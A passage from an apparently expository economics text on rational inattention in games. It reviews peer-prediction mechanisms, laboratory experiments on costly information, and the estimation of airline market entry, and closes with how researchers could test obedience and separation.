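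Someone who is impressed values the product at 2/3, and someone who isn't values it at 0. The average report is therefore 2/3 after the first kind of demonstration and about 1/3 after the second. The true average is close to 1/2 in both cases, so the company would do better to guess 1/2 without asking anyone.

Camara and colleagues' remedy is to pay people to predict the average of everyone else's reports. If people share the same mistakes, learning one's own value helps to predict that average. For example, someone who was impressed by the demonstration but then discovers that the product is worthless to her knows that the demonstration impressed everybody. With large enough rewards, people learn until their remaining mistakes are almost unrelated, which then cancel out in a large sample. The company identifies the average value in at least one equilibrium, and in every equilibrium it does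 at least as well as if it knew the prior and asked nobody.

This guarantee doesn't extend to how many people would buy at a given price. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be *α* or −*α*, independently of everyone else's, and is too expensive to learn. Everyone then reports 0 whatever *α* is. At a price of 0.5, half of an informed population would buy if *α* were 1, but nobody would if it were 0.25. Betting doesn't help, because people can't use their own values to predict other people's reports. Camara and colleagues prove that for statistics like this, which depend on how spread out values are, no mechanism can guarantee an estimate even as good as the company's uninformed guess in every equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, they find that only the average and rescaled versions of it meet both of the guarantees that hold for the average.

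A planner who must choose one policy for everyone and wants to maximise total welfare needs to know only the average. Camara and colleagues therefore propose a similar scheme for citizens' assemblies, in which members vote and earn rewards for predicting the margin. These results assume the planner can recruit any number of people and pay them any amount, so they do not show how well the schemes would work with small samples and limited budgets.

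## Evidence from experiments and markets

In the equilibria described so far, players correctly predict what others will learn and choose their own information accordingly. Economists can test whether people do this in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and know the true state, but they have done so for only a few games. Much of the evidence on information costs comes from people making decisions alone.

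### Buyers who check suspicious prices

In 2024, David Almog and Daniel Martin published an experiment with 238 people at Hamburg University. A product was worth 100 or 50 points to the buyer, with equal probability, and each point was a 1% chance of winning €20. The more valuable product always cost 50. The seller decided how often to charge 50 instead of 25 for the less valuable one. The buyer saw the price but could learn the value only by adding up 20 numbers within two minutes. A buyer who refused an offer got 12.5 points.

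Some sellers got nothing when a buyer refused and others got 20 points, so the second group risked less by overcharging. The buyers' payoffs were the same in both groups. The buyers' mistakes in the table are from the last eight of 16 rounds.

| | Seller gets 0 after a refusal | Seller gets 20 after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers charge 50 for the low-value product | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Buyers' average estimate of that rate | 50.8% | 61.8% |
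| Buyers refuse the high-value product at 50 | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Buyers accept the low-value product at 50 | 18.2% | 13.7% |

Buyers expected the second group to overcharge more, and they made fewer mistakes of both kinds, although the fall in the last row could be due to chance. They seem to have paid more attention only because they expected more overcharging.

The results contradict mutual information costs. Under those costs, a buyer who acquires any information should be equally sure of the value when she refuses, however suspicious she was at the start, just as Ann ended up 73% sure of her choice whether she started at 50% or 60%. More suspicious buyers should therefore refuse more often, and mistakenly refuse more high-value products. In the experiment, they refused fewer high-value products. Among the products refused at a price of 50, the share worth 100 fell from 42% to 29% when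 buyers were more suspicious. Almog and Martin find that the choices are consistent with a cost that depends only on the signal the buyer chooses, not on her prior.

The choices also fail obedience if buyers care only about points. When buyers in the first group refused an offer at a price of 50, accepting would have given them 0.42 × 50 = 21 points on average, compared with 12.5 for refusing. Almog and Martin attribute these refusals to a dislike of accepting unfair offers, which earlier bargaining experiments had also found. The first group's choices satisfy obedience if paying 50 for the low-value product feels at least as bad as losing 14.7 points.

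### Senders who make the truth hard to read

In *Communication, Perception, and Strategic Obfuscation*, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen ran an experiment in which a sender can make the state harder to read, and a receiver then decides how closely to look. Senders obfuscated strategically. When messages were obscure, the receivers' choices, taken together, passed a version of the test for improving attention cycles, so no swap of information between treatments would have raised their total payoff.

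Receivers did worse in the experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018). The sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes. The published version suggests that receivers may not have realised why senders chose complexity, or may have overestimated their ability to deal with it.

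### When both players have to learn

In these three experiments, only one player had to work to learn the state. In Spurlino's (2026) *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, both players had to. A "red" player and a "blue" player each accept or reject a deal, which is equally likely to be red or blue. If both accept, the player whose colour matches the deal gets 90 points and the other gets 10. Otherwise, each gets 30. Each player can learn the deal's colour by judging whether a grid contains more red or more blue dots.

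Grids were easy (100 dots, with eight more of one colour) or hard (225 dots, with five more). Working alone, people judged 84% of easy grids and 61% of hard ones correctly. In the game, players knew which kind of grid their opponent had. A player should accept fewer deals when the opponent has an easy grid, because that opponent is better at rejecting deals that would help the player and accepting deals that would hurt the player.

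The 100 subjects, recruited online, each played 120 rounds. They responded strongly to the difficulty of their own grid, but on average hardly at all to that of their opponent's. When Spurlino grouped them by their response to the opponent's grid, 95 were in a group that barely reacted and five in one that reacted strongly. The subjects also underestimated what their opponents knew. They thought that opponents with easy grids accepted favourable deals about 26 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, but the true difference was almost 50 points.

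Spurlino then had 40 other people play against a computer that accepted deals at announced rates that matched the first group's average behaviour. When the computer imitated an opponent with an easy grid, it accepted 30% of deals that favoured the subject and 80% of the others. Accepting a favourable deal therefore gained the subject 0.3 × 60 = 18 points on average, and accepting an unfavourable one lost 0.8 × 20 = 16. When the computer imitated an opponent with a hard grid, the average gain was 30 points and the average loss was 13. This time, subjects accepted more deals against the less accurate, hard-grid opponent, as the theory predicts.

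People can therefore adjust their attention when they know how an opponent behaves, but they find it hard to predict how the opponent's knowledge will affect that behaviour. Spurlino thinks this explains why his results differ from Almog and Martin's, since their buyers only had to predict a seller's pricing. This difficulty is a problem for any model in which one player's purchase of information depends on what information another is expected to buy. However, subjects got no feedback between rounds, so the experiment did not test whether they would learn to predict their opponents with experience.

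Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino also tested coordination in global games, in experiments published in 2020. Subjects with very precise signals came close to the efficient equilibrium, in which players invest whenever investing together pays, although the theory predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the investment game with *r* = 1, such behavior would mean a threshold near 0 instead of 0.5. Szkup and Trevino attribute the difference to beliefs, because subjects were too optimistic about others when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were imprecise.

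### Measuring one person's costs

With only one player, an experimenter can measure information costs by changing the reward. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time when a correct answer pays 10, and 80% of the time when it pays 20. At the lower reward, raising her accuracy from 70% to 80% would have earned her an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1. She chose not to, so the extra accuracy must cost her at least 1. At the higher reward it earned her 0.1 × 20 = 2 and she did acquire it, so it must cost her at most 2. Testing more reward levels narrows these limits and traces out her cost function.

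Dewan and Neligh (2020) address this problem in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*. They begin with evidence of limited attention outside the laboratory. For example, shoppers underreact to sales taxes that are not prominent, and people visit only a few websites before buying something online. These findings show that people miss useful information, but they don't identify the cost of acquiring it, because the researcher doesn't control what it is worth.

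Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) tested rational inattention theory with four experiments, which varied the available actions, the reward for a correct choice and the prior. They showed each subject the same problem many times to estimate how often the subject took each action in each state. Subjects were more attentive when the reward was higher, as the theory requires, but their accuracy rose more slowly than the mutual information model predicts.

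The mutual-information model predicts that a change in the prior leaves the beliefs behind each action unchanged. Dean and Neligh's subjects largely satisfied this prediction, but Almog and Martin's buyers violated it. The model therefore fails in different ways in the two settings. It correctly predicts that people learn more when more is at stake, but it doesn't reliably predict how much more, and in a game it can wrongly predict the direction in which mistakes change.

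### Estimating a game from market data

Outside a laboratory, an economist usually can't observe players' payoffs or what information they acquire. Jeong's method applies to markets that each of two firms may enter. A firm earns nothing if it stays out. If it enters, it earns a base profit, minus a loss if its rival also enters, plus a random shock. Neither firm knows its own shock, but each can learn about it at a mutual information cost. The economist observes which firms entered each market and characteristics such as the market's size.

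Measuring the effect of competition requires something that affects only the rival's profit. Suppose two markets are identical for one firm, but its rival enters the first 40% of the time and the second 80%. Researchers can use the model to infer, from the firm's own entry rates, the profit it expects before learning anything about the shock. If this is 0.20 in the first market and 0.10 in the second, the rival's entry must reduce the firm's profit by 0.25, and its profit when the rival stays out must be 0.30.

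This method does not identify information costs separately from payoffs. If profits, shocks and the unit cost of information all doubled, no firm's choices would change. Jeong therefore sets the unit cost to 1 and estimates profits relative to it. Estimating the cost in dollars would require other evidence, such as company accounts or research budgets.

The application uses 7,882 routes between US airports in the second quarter of 2010. It treats ten low-cost airlines as one player and all other airlines as another. The low-cost group served 23% of the routes and the other group 77%. The application assumes that a group's market presence, the share of all routes from the two airports that an airline in the group already serves, affects only that group's profit. This assumption would fail if an airline with a large presence also raised its rivals' costs, for example by occupying scarce gates.

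Jeong compares the results with those from a standard model, in which each group knows its own profit shock exactly and has no information to buy.

| Effect on profit | Low-cost, costly information | Others, costly information | Low-cost, shock known | Others, shock known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market presence | 16.41 | 2.51 | 62.92 | 9.63 |
| Market size | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Rival enters | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
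| Constant | −1.08 | −0.70 | −4.12 | −2.86 |

Jeong concludes that the standard model may exaggerate the importance of market presence and size. But much of the difference between the models is a matter of scale. For a group that enters half the time, raising expected profit by 0.1 increases the probability of entry by about 12 percentage points in the model with costly information and by 4 in the standard one. The same behaviour therefore produces larger estimates in the standard model.

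Ratios within a column avoid this problem. For the other airlines, entry by a low-cost rival cancels out the benefit of 7.8 percentage points of market presence in the model with costly information, and 3.4 points in the model where the shock is known. The effect of competition relative to presence is therefore more than twice as large when the model includes information costs. For the low-cost group, the effect of competition is not statistically significant in either model.

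The model with costly information also fits the data better, with a log likelihood of −5,839 compared with −5,987 for the standard model. However, some of the improvement may come from the flexible preliminary estimate of each group's own entry probability used in its predictions, which the standard model doesn't require.

Jeong calculates that the low-cost group acquires an average of 0.036 nats of information per route and the other group 0.054, and attributes the difference to the low-cost airlines' focus on efficiency. This comparison depends on the application setting both the standard deviation of the shock and the unit cost of information to 1. Setting one of them to 1 is a harmless choice of units, but setting both assumes that the cost of information relative to uncertainty is the same for both groups. In equilibrium, the amount of information a group acquires then depends only on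 its entry probability, and is highest when that probability is one half. The lower figure for low-cost airlines therefore reflects their more predictable entry, and separate evidence would be needed to show that they do less research.

### What a test of obedience and separation would need

Denti and Ravid point out that their theorem lets researchers test for rational inattention in games by checking whether the observed outcome satisfies obedience and separation. To check either constraint, a researcher needs to know the payoffs and observe the state and all the players' actions together. Ann and Bob's game has 18 combinations of actions and state, so estimating the probability of each one takes many rounds.

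Obedience is the easier constraint to test because it is linear. If each pair of subjects satisfies it, the average over all pairs does too, so researchers can pool data from subjects who have different information or play different equilibria.

Pooling data from different pairs of subjects can create false violations of separation. In the game with two Nash equilibria and no other separated outcome, some pairs might play one equilibrium and the rest might play the other. Each pair would satisfy separation, but the pooled data would look as if players were using a shared signal that nobody would pay for. The researcher would need enough data to analyse each pair separately, or evidence that all the pairs behave alike.

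Separation also requires tightly controlled payoffs. No finite amount of data could reveal a violation in a generic game, so the researcher has to choose a game with exact ties, such as Ann and Bob's. But subjects may not value equal payments equally. They might enjoy funding a project, for example, or find waiting dull. A difference of 0.01 is enough to break the tie in Ann and Bob's game, whereas in Almog and Martin's experiment, feelings about fairness had to be worth at least 14.7 points to explain the choices.

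Selling signals at known prices would make the test more robust. If the coarser edition of Ann and Bob's newsletter cost 0.05 less than the full one, Ann should buy the coarser edition unless, when Bob waits, she prefers waiting to funding A by more than 0.1. The researcher could compare her choices with those of subjects who get the full edition for free and so have no reason to avoid moving in and out of the market together.

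### Predictions without a test

Spurlino (2026) names three earlier experiments on rational inattention in games: one by Almog and Martin, one by de Clippel and Rozen, and one by Jin and colleagues. Like his own, they do not test separation in a game where several players buy information. No experiment appears to have tested Denti and Ravid's prediction that players who buy information can end up worse off than players who are given it. Such a test would have to measure what players give up to get information, which is easier when they pay money for signals than when they exert mental effort.

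The predictions about learning what others know also seem to be untested. An experimenter could let investors buy reports on one another's signals and see whether cheap reports lead them to the risk-dominant action, as Denti predicts under mutual information costs. An experiment could also test Ravid, Roesler and Szentes's result that a buyer can be much worse off when information is nearly free than when she already has it. The experimenter could tell some buyers their exact value and charge others a very small fee to learn it, with sellers setting prices in both cases.
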